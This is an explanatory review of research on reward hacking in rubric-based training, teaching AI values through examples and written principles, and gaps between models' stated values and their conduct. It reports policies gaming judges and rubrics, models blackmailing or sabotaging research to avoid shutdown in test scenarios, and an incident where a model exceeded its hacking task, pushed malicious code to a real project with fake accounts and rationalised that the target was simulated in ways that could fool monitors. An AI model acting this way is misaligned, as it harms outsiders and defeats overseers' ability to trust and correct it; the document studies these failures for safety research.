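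*RRC* tested this idea on policies built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives their scores on AlpacaEval2, an automatic test of open-ended chat. The policy scored 27.4% before this training.

| Source of the reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit model's score | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Generative model's verdict probability | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Generative model's wins within the group | 36.4% | 38.7% |
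| Wins against fixed responses, majority of eight votes | 37.5% | 41.3% |

With the smaller reward model, switching from an explicit to a generative model added 0.9 points, and using ranking to turn the generative model's verdicts into rewards added another 5.0. The second change did not alter the reward model, so the model's format and training can't explain that gain. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, because ranking requires more comparisons. Converting the explicit model's scores into ranks would test whether ranking improves that reward too.

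This mismatch can't explain the results of Raychev and colleagues, because their training method used the judge's choices between pairs directly and never converted them into scores.

### How a policy exploits a rubric

The judges so far used a general sense of quality. A rubric is more specific: it lists the criteria that a response to a particular prompt should meet, and a judge model decides which ones it does meet. If every criterion has a positive weight, the reward is

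R = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

This has the same form as the cleaning robot's linear rule, except that the features are sentences and a language model measures them. It can therefore fail if the language model measures a feature wrongly or if the list of features leaves out something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two failures separately. They trained policies, mainly a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on medical and science questions. The training judge was either the relatively weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference evaluator.

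#### Mistakes in applying the criteria

At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept increasing while the panel's scores leveled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward.

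The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

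#### Criteria that reward adding content

The second failure occurred even when the judges were strong. The panel of three models compared responses from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those from the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%.

On a seven-point scale, ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 points, while those for factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rating for overall quality fell by 1.02.

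Most of the criteria reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting. In a sample of 500 prompts, these criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing every way an answer could be false, irrelevant or too long is much harder than listing what it should mention.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine ask for particular facts, and the tenth asks for no false statements. A short, accurate answer with four of the facts scores 0.5. A long answer with all nine facts and several false statements scores 0.9, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. Training would therefore favor the long answer.

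The trained policy changed in this direction. It met more of the content criteria after training (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the criteria about errors and unwanted content (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its responses also grew longer and contained more false claims. This pattern supports the explanation, but it is a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that future work test the explanation directly by giving the error criteria more weight and checking whether the decline disappears.

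The panel's judgments without a rubric may be wrong, because language models can miss medical omissions that a good rubric would catch and may favor shorter answers. But the fall in correctness is harder to attribute to taste, and all three models agreed on the direction of the change.

A second rubric may not reveal the problem. On HealthBench, a medical test with physician-written criteria, the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training. HealthBench also gives 76% of its weight to criteria that reward including content, so a policy can raise its score by adding more.

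Like the cleaning robot's written instruction, a rubric protects only what its writers thought to mention, because anything left out effectively has a weight of zero.

### Planting a known bias

In most real training runs, nobody knows which preference of the judge a policy will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding known biases on purpose. They describe a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

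score = true quality + bias + noise

They define reward hacking as a rise in average bias while average true quality stays level or falls. Noise tends to average out over many responses, but a bias favors the same feature every time, so a policy can learn to produce that feature.

In the experiments, a judge scored each response against a rubric, and this score stood in for true quality. A second judge checked for a planted feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The feature was particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the response itself, or a specific format. The researchers tried each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model each time.

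Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. It did not appear with blessings on the instruction-following data or with the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

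On the instruction-following data, the policy began exploiting the bias toward particular words at about step 116, the format bias at about step 301 and the bias toward self-praise at about step 478. This order matched how often each feature had occurred in good responses during the first 60 steps. The odds of the favored words appearing were about 9% higher in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, while the odds of self-praise appearing were about 50% lower.

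When a feature already correlates with success, training on the honest part of the reward makes that feature more common, so the policy collects the bonus more often. Wang and colleagues saw this relationship in only six runs, but it suggests that developers could look for features that often accompany good responses early in training and check whether the judge rewards those features for their own sake.

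### Hiding part of the rubric

An unchanging rubric gives a policy a fixed target. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric hacking as overfitting to a single estimate of what makes a response good. One remedy is to vary that estimate during training.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, and evaluation still uses every criterion.

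GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on medical rubrics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference evaluator. Without dropout, the policy's score from Claude on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult set of medical questions, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini on the same test rose to 72%. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern.

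The table compares three versions of the 8-billion-parameter policy. Scores for the medical policies come from HealthBench-Hard, and scores for the science policies come from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
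| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised the late score on ResearchQA by 7 points. On HealthBench-Hard, the largest gain was 3 points, with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The peak scores changed much less, so dropout mainly slows the decline. Even with half the criteria dropped, the ResearchQA score fell by 16.4 points from its peak to step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout, but finding the peak requires a reference evaluator, which here cost about twenty times as much as the training judge.

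Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the late HealthBench-Hard score to slightly below that of ordinary training, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's responses also lowered the late score, to 27.0%. That method may concentrate training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

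#### Why dropping criteria might help

The paper's explanation starts with how dropout affects two kinds of advantage. Suppose one response beats the others on a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another beats them on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. With the full rubric, both have an advantage of 4. If each criterion is independently dropped with a 50% chance, both advantages average 2. But the first response's advantage is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1.

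A response that is better in many ways therefore gives a steadier training signal than one that exploits a single criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when several of them repeat each other. If three criteria ask for clear organization in different words, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the policy can still earn reward with the same template. The researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes all three half the time. This improved the reference score further in both subjects and at every model size.

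Dropout can't make up for criteria missing from the full rubric, since every reduced rubric lacks them too. The reported tests are poorly suited to detecting this problem because the reference evaluator also graded responses against rubrics. A comparison without a rubric, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues made, would show whether policies trained with dropout also avoid the fall in correctness and conciseness.

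### Scoring several attributes

A numerical reward model can also learn to score several qualities separately. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, note that researchers have mostly tested defenses against reward hacking on material similar to the reward model's training data. They found that leading methods did much worse on unfamiliar material, and that adding scores for individual attributes helped.

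Attribute scores are expensive to collect, so a model that learns only from them often performs poorly. Zhang and colleagues therefore train two outputs on the same hidden representation. One learns an overall score from pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the other learns to predict the attribute scores. Training on attribute scores made the overall score harder to exploit on unfamiliar material, and training on pairs made the predicted attribute scores more accurate. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed a baseline with 70 billion.

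One reason this could work appears in the cleaning robot example, where overall ratings couldn't separate dirt removal from noise. If people also rated cleanliness alone in cases where the two differ, the model would have to represent them separately. The benefit would then come from extra information about the responses.

Both outputs in this method are numbers, so a reward model can become more robust off-distribution without expressing any values in words. But the attribute scores also add training data that an ordinary reward model never receives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. A fair comparison with rubrics would give both methods the same judgments about each attribute, as numerical labels for one and written criteria for the other, and then train a policy against each.

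## Teaching values by examples and by written principles

A developer can teach a language model a value by showing it examples of someone acting well, or by telling it what the value is and why it matters. For the cleaning robot, the examples might be recordings of a careful robot that never breaks a vase. These recordings are consistent with the idea that vases matter, but also with the idea that a robot should stay away from shelves. A page explaining that people own the vases and would be sorry to lose them makes clear which idea is right, and the same reason applies to lamps. The explanation should therefore help in new situations, provided the model acts on what it reads.

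### Anthropic's argument for explaining rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on this assumption. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values the company wants the models to have. It acknowledges that strict rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and leave less room for manipulation, and it includes a few absolute prohibitions. But rules often fail to anticipate a situation, so most of the document sets out considerations for the models to weigh, and it gives reasons for the rules it contains.

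They also expect explained rules to generalize better. In their view, training a model on even a narrow behavior can change its picture of what kind of agent it is. Suppose a developer trains a model to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might infer that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to, and this trait could affect how it behaves in very different conversations.

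Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its own and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several ways of correcting this fault. They used three fictional scenarios in which the model had a strong goal and came across an unethical way to achieve it, which was blackmail in one, sabotaging research in another and framing someone for a crime in the third. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

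The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like those in the test. They generated tens of thousands of them, collected responses and kept about 10,000 in which a judge model found no misconduct. Every example showed an AI resisting a temptation, yet training on them lowered the misconduct rate only to 15%.

Next, they added instructions before the model wrote its responses. In the most effective version, they told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly within established rules, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They again kept only responses without misconduct and deleted the added instructions before training. Training on the new examples lowered the rate to about 3%. The result was similar when every dataset had 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the drop.

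Both sets of examples show an AI that behaves well, but the set written with added instructions includes more discussion of why. In one response written without them, an AI that inspects ships reasons mostly about vessel safety and rejects sabotage in a couple of sentences. In one written with them, an AI considers altering performance data, recognizes this as falsification, and decides to object openly to the unfair comparison that tempted it. The first AI makes no such objection, so the added instructions could change what the AIs in the examples do as well as the reasons they give.

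### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on cases that resemble a test can improve the test score without improving behavior elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The AI declines to name a threshold, suggests allowing fast automatic actions that are easy to reverse, and recommends involving the people responsible for operations.

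| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misconduct in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, filtered for good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like cases with more ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more cases | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on test-like cases can therefore hide a problem by removing the symptom that developers measure and leaving related faults in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example. Anthropic trained it on test-like cases and its blackmail rate fell to nearly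 zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways.

Claude first wrote the advice with part of the constitution in view, then a new instance of Claude reviewed the whole conversation and rewrote the response to fit the relevant section more closely. When the researchers skipped this rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as with no added training. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the user's question, raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

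Training on advice was therefore not enough by itself. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an example matter more than the action, and the rewriting result is consistent with this. But rewriting can also make the advice more honest, more cautious or better in other ways. To isolate the effect of the reasons, one could train a second model on the finished responses with only the sentences that explain the advice removed.

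### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution through documents that described Claude or discussed its principles instead of showing it at work. Claude wrote these as imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and also wrote stories about AIs that behave admirably. The researchers trained a base model, which has learned only to predict text, on these documents and stories and then on ordinary chat data. With a large set of them, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% above, which averages three scenarios and comes from a finished model.

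The documents contained almost nothing that resembled the test. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and described the character's motives and feelings. The blackmail rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

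To compare formats more directly, the researchers turned each set of documents into chats. Claude wrote a question for each document, and the answer was a lightly reworded version of the text. The models trained on documents knew the constitution better than those trained on chats and made up less about it, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents, so it treats what it reads there as true. From chats, it might instead learn that the assistant tends to invent answers to questions about itself.

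An independent experiment found a larger difference, but under less equal conditions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to show compassion for animals. Training on about 3,000 documents raised its score on a test of animal welfare dilemmas to 77%, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. However, the model learned from about 27 times as many tokens of documents (5.12 million) as of answers (0.19 million). The documents' advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

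Their documents described institutions that considered animal welfare and got better results, without moral arguments or instructions to care about animals. If such documents can change a model's judgments, the benefit of documents need not come from the reasons in them.

### Learned reasons or a changed expectation

Kutasov and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. One is that the model learns ethical reasoning that it can apply to new cases. The other is that training changes the model's predictions about how AIs behave. A base model is trained on a great deal of science fiction, and a prompt about an AI facing shutdown resembles the start of a dramatic story. Where safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model may continue the story as similar stories in its pretraining data do. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of chats without tools, so it didn't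 cover an AI acting on its own.

A test that changed the AI's name supports the second explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the prompt had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude." The situation and the ethical reasons were the same, so the model's good conduct partly depended on recognizing its own character. The stories fit both explanations because they show AIs behaving well and describe their motives.

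OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports evidence against a simple version of either explanation. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained the first on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs chose a good action, the second on as many documents in which AIs chose a bad one, and the third on neither set. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

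On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked as expected. On more realistic chat tests, the two versions trained on documents about good and bad AIs mostly scored alike, and both scored at least as well as the third. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. These documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative, so adding reasons to documents doesn't guarantee better behavior.

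The experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. OpenAI's documents described AIs in general, while many of Anthropic's described the character the model would later play. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, but such training may be needed for the documents to affect how a model acts. Even in OpenAI's tests, the version trained on documents about good AIs did better on a blackmail scenario, the kind of test on which Anthropic saw its improvement.

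### Reciting principles without holding them

A model trained on millions of words about a constitution might learn to quote it without changing how it acts. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by comparing models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents. The models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. Memorization alone would not produce this pattern, but the amount of training also varied across the models, so more documents could have improved recall and conduct separately.

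Later reinforcement learning improved the models' factual recall of the constitution but not their scores on open-ended questions. The models also gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. This gap remained when the training data included high-quality answers in line with the constitution, and the researchers found it even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what Claude is supposed to believe without fully applying it to itself. The values a model states are also an imperfect guide to how it behaves.

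### Rewarding good conduct

Despite the results on test-like cases, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that a model can learn broad values from conduct alone, at least when training rewards good conduct instead of asking the model to imitate it. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they wrote realistic conversations that called for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. The model wrote its own responses, and its reward depended on criteria written for each case.

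These conversations made up 5% of the training data. A comparison model used the same amount of training computation but only standard data. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behavior, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in its favor on 30 tests and against it on three.

The researchers then restricted the added conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, for example, it scored 40.0% for avoiding cheating, compared with 13.6% for the comparison model. The health conversations didn't cover coding, so the model had applied a more general habit.

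The contrast with Anthropic's first experiment is limited because the examples differed in variety. The OpenAI conversations covered varied situations and conflicting interests, while Anthropic's filtered cases all repeated one kind of temptation. OpenAI's criteria were also written principles, although they affected the model only through the reward, as in other training with rubrics. Broad improvement therefore does not require reasons in the training text. Examples may be enough if they are varied and someone selects or rewards them according to a good account of the value.

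### The same cases under different principles

A model can also learn a principle from examples written to follow it. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, wrote four short constitutions. Three followed ethical theories that judge acts by consequences, duties or virtues. The fourth described an AI that should accept human authority and serve human ends. A large model used each constitution to revise answers to the same harmful requests. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the revised answers without showing it the constitution.

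Some of the resulting models were trained on only one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts, but still became safer in general. More than 90% of the original model's responses to harmful requests were unsafe, and even the least effective narrow training lowered this figure by about 56 percentage points.

The researchers also asked the models whether they endorsed ethical statements. Models trained under the consequence-based constitution agreed more with utilitarian statements, and those trained under the duty-based one agreed more with statements about unconditional moral rules. Both groups were trained on the same requests, and the right response was usually to refuse, so the models must have learned the difference from the wording and reasons in the answers.

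The results were less clear for the other two constitutions. The original model already tended to agree with statements about virtue, and the model trained to defer to humans often hedged. The ranking of the constitutions also depended on the training data. The virtue-based model was safest after training on varied requests, but the consequence-based model was safest after training on harassment requests alone. A principle that works best on familiar material may not generalize best from a narrow set of cases.

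### A value and a surface trait that always occur together

In all these experiments, someone who knew the intended value wrote, rewarded or selected the training material. An assistant that learns from a user's choices has to infer the value from them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this by first linking a value to a surface trait and then separating the two.

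In one case, a user repeatedly chooses between AI legal assistants. The chosen assistant always tries to prevent harm and gives frequent updates. The rejected one concentrates on correcting past errors and gives updates only when necessary. The model then predicts the user's choice between two new assistants:

| | Value | Surface trait |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in every example | Preventing harm | Frequent updates |
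| Rejected in every example | Correcting past errors | Few updates |
| First new option | Preventing harm | Few updates |
| Second new option | Correcting past errors | Frequent updates |

A model predicts the first new option if it has learned the value and the second if it has learned the surface trait. The benchmark covers 11 values, such as justice, fidelity and tradition, in eight areas including health care and finance. Human raters judged the surface traits shallower than the values.

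Nine models followed the value in 30% of cases on average. Guessing would give 50%, so the models tended to follow the surface trait rather than choosing at random. The rates ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The rate also depended on the value, and was 51% when the user's choices reflected tradition.

The researchers then told the models to rely on the user's underlying values instead of shallow preferences, without saying what those values were. The average rose only to 33%. Asking the models to write a short rationale before answering lowered it to 25%, apparently because the rationales often mentioned the surface trait.

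These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are far more capable, so the 30% is not an estimate of their performance. The trend with size gives no reason to expect that scale alone fixed the problem, but it comes from five pairs of these models, and training methods have changed since.

The examples also don't determine the answer, since someone who always chooses frequent updates may want them for their own sake. The benchmark therefore measures which of two equally supported explanations a model prefers, just as the robot's ratings could have supported either dirt or noise. None of the three human studies gave people the main prediction task, so we don't know how often a person would follow the value.

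A short calculation shows why more examples of the same kind can't help. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the value explains the choices, compared with the trait, are

odds after the examples = odds before × P(choices if value) / P(choices if trait)

Both explanations predict every choice equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the odds never change. A model that starts with odds of 3 to 7 in favor of the value will still give it a probability of 30% after any number of examples. In the experiment, models followed the value 31% of the time with the fewest examples and 30% of the time with 40.

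### How much a written profile keeps

In real choices, a value and a surface trait rarely correlate so perfectly. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a short text can replace a record of someone's ratings. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a description of the values that could explain them. A second model reads the profile and predicts the person's other ratings.

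On one question, whether it is acceptable not to get a vaccine, the second model assigned a 92% probability to "moral" when the profile emphasized individual liberty, and a 94% probability to "immoral" when the profile put the collective good first.

To measure how much a profile keeps, the researchers trained the second model separately on each kind of information about a person. They compared its prediction loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual rating), with that of a version that knew nothing about the person. The usable information is the amount by which the loss falls:

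information = loss without it − loss with it

If the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the original ratings and 0.85 with a profile, the ratings lower it by 0.20 and the profile by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the usable information. In the experiment, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% on each of four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments. In the moral judgments dataset, each profile described a value, right or duty instead of a human rater.

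The original ratings still predicted better on all four datasets. A profile contains no information about the person beyond the ratings that produced it, but a user can read and correct it, which is hard to do with hundreds of ratings. The quality of the writer also matters, since profiles written by two smaller Gemma models did not help significantly on the toxicity data.

Assigning each person to one of two profiles kept 51% of the usable information in the political data and 60% in the toxicity data. The other two datasets needed many more distinctions, so the results support the idea that people's values differ along only a few dimensions for some kinds of judgment, but not for all.

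These tests used new people, but the questions came from the same datasets as the training material, so they don't show whether a profile or the original ratings would predict better in an unfamiliar domain. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that several values may fit the same ratings and that the model writing the profile may pick one arbitrarily.

### Inferring a value and being told it

To use a value in a new case, a model has to identify the value and then work out which option serves it. The experiments test these two steps under different conditions, so the low score on the Deep Value Benchmark may not conflict with the success of value profiles and Anthropic's training on principles.

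Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the second step on its own. They told language models which value a user preferred and asked which of two assistants the user would choose. The models picked the option that matched the value 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. This test was easier because the models hadn't just read a series of choices that pointed to a competing surface trait. A stated value might have less influence after a long series of such choices.

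Sorensen and colleagues' method includes both steps, but their data don't distinguish values from surface traits. Anything that helps predict a person's ratings improves a profile's score, including a tolerance for profanity or a liking for simple answers. A profile can therefore keep most of the usable information without identifying what the person cares about most.

In Anthropic's experiments, some training responses included reasoning that helped identify the value behind the behavior. An AI that ignores an opportunity for blackmail might be respecting someone's privacy or only sticking to its assigned task. A response that explains the refusal makes the first interpretation more likely. This would explain why filtered examples had little effect while examples with reasoning had a large one. The comparison is loose, however, because the benchmark's models read examples in a prompt, while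 Anthropic's training changed the model's weights.

Training can also improve the second step. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method, Reflect-Reasoning, that teaches a model to reason about whatever principles it receives instead of learning a fixed set. It was tested on five models with principles absent from training. Judges preferred its responses in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with models that had the principles in their standing instructions, and in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with models explicitly instructed to reflect on the principles. The improvement extended to medical and financial principles, which were unlike anything in training.

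These are relative preferences, so they don't show how often the responses fully complied. Better compliance also makes the wording of a principle more important, because a model will more consistently follow even a badly worded one, such as the cleaning robot's ban on breaking anything.

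## Stated values and actual conduct in frontier models

A language model trained on written principles can usually explain them. If those principles also govern its conduct, its answer to "Would this be harmful?" should predict what it does in situations its training did not cover. Such predictions often fail for people, who, as Millidge noted, act against values they profess. Researchers can test whether they hold for a model by observing what it does in a situation and separately asking it about the same situation.

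### An attack the model called harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

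During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this mistake explained the attack. If it did, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the model.

On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue from the edited summary in a simulation for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

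After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But its attack rate didn't change, and with all 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Prohibiting the attack directly therefore prevented most of the attacks, but giving the model the facts that made the attack harmful prevented none. This is a problem for the idea that principles extend to new cases, because a model with a principle such as "do not harm outsiders" should be able to apply it to the facts of a case without a separate prohibition for each harmful act. Mythos 5 had the facts and drew the right conclusion when asked, but it mostly needed a sentence prohibiting the specific act. In this respect it behaved more like a table, which needs an entry for every case,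 than like a general rule.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The answers were also about harm and the limits of the task, and a model could recognize a harm without being motivated to avoid it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the models held a value and then violated it. The question may also matter, because it directs the model's attention to harm, while a difficult hacking task directs it to the next technical step.

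Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the detailed information about the training that they needed to test this. Kutasov and colleagues found large gains from training on principles, but their main tests used short fictional dilemmas, so their results don't rule out failures on long tasks.

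### How the models justified the attack

The researchers could read the models' full written reasoning. It included explicit thought about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model.

On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic argues that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and acts anyway. A reminder could help a model that misses the harm, since its values may be adequate but unused. It adds nothing when the model already recognizes the harm. A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of which case applies, because it may leave out what determined the action.

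When the models did consider harm, they often concluded that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues judged 15 kinds of argument for this conclusion clearly invalid. For example, the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, from which Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

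Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than any other model in the study. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes had been careless, some would probably have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. The researchers regard this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that allows it to continue.

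Values expressed in words are especially vulnerable to this problem. Rocha and colleagues' argument implies that a rule is only as reliable as whatever determines when it applies. In the attack, the model pursuing the goal also judged whether the rule applied, so its mistakes could favor the goal, much as policy-induced shift produces more of the inputs that a reward model overrates. Clearer wording wouldn't help if the model misjudges the facts.

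Motivated reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which Anthropic noted that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify it.

Stated values and conduct sometimes agree. Anthropic's blog describes models that sabotaged AI research when they objected to an experiment. Their objections predicted the sabotage, but they carried it out in secret.

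### Lower rates in newer models

Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behavior severe. Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer Claude models attacked less often. In the experiment with edited summaries, Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks for the researchers to analyze.

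XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether newer models attack less often because they are better trained or because they more often recognize a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think test recognition may account for part of the improvement. Opus 5.5 more often wrote that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. To the extent that this explains the lower rate, the improvement might not carry over to real work that doesn't look like a test.

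The same problem affects the evidence against the older models, which might behave better if they were sure the people involved were real. But the July attack did involve real people, and some models describe their surroundings as simulated even during ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful conduct in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model has noted that it is in one.

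In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment with edited summaries because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

These studies can't show whether values stored in another format would have worked better, because the models differ in many ways and nobody tested two versions of one model with the same abilities but differently stored values. A table or a weighted sum of features couldn't have produced this gap between stated values and conduct, because neither outputs statements that its choices could contradict. But either could have given the attack a high score, and then there would have been no correct statement to reveal the mistake.

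### Penalizing what a model writes

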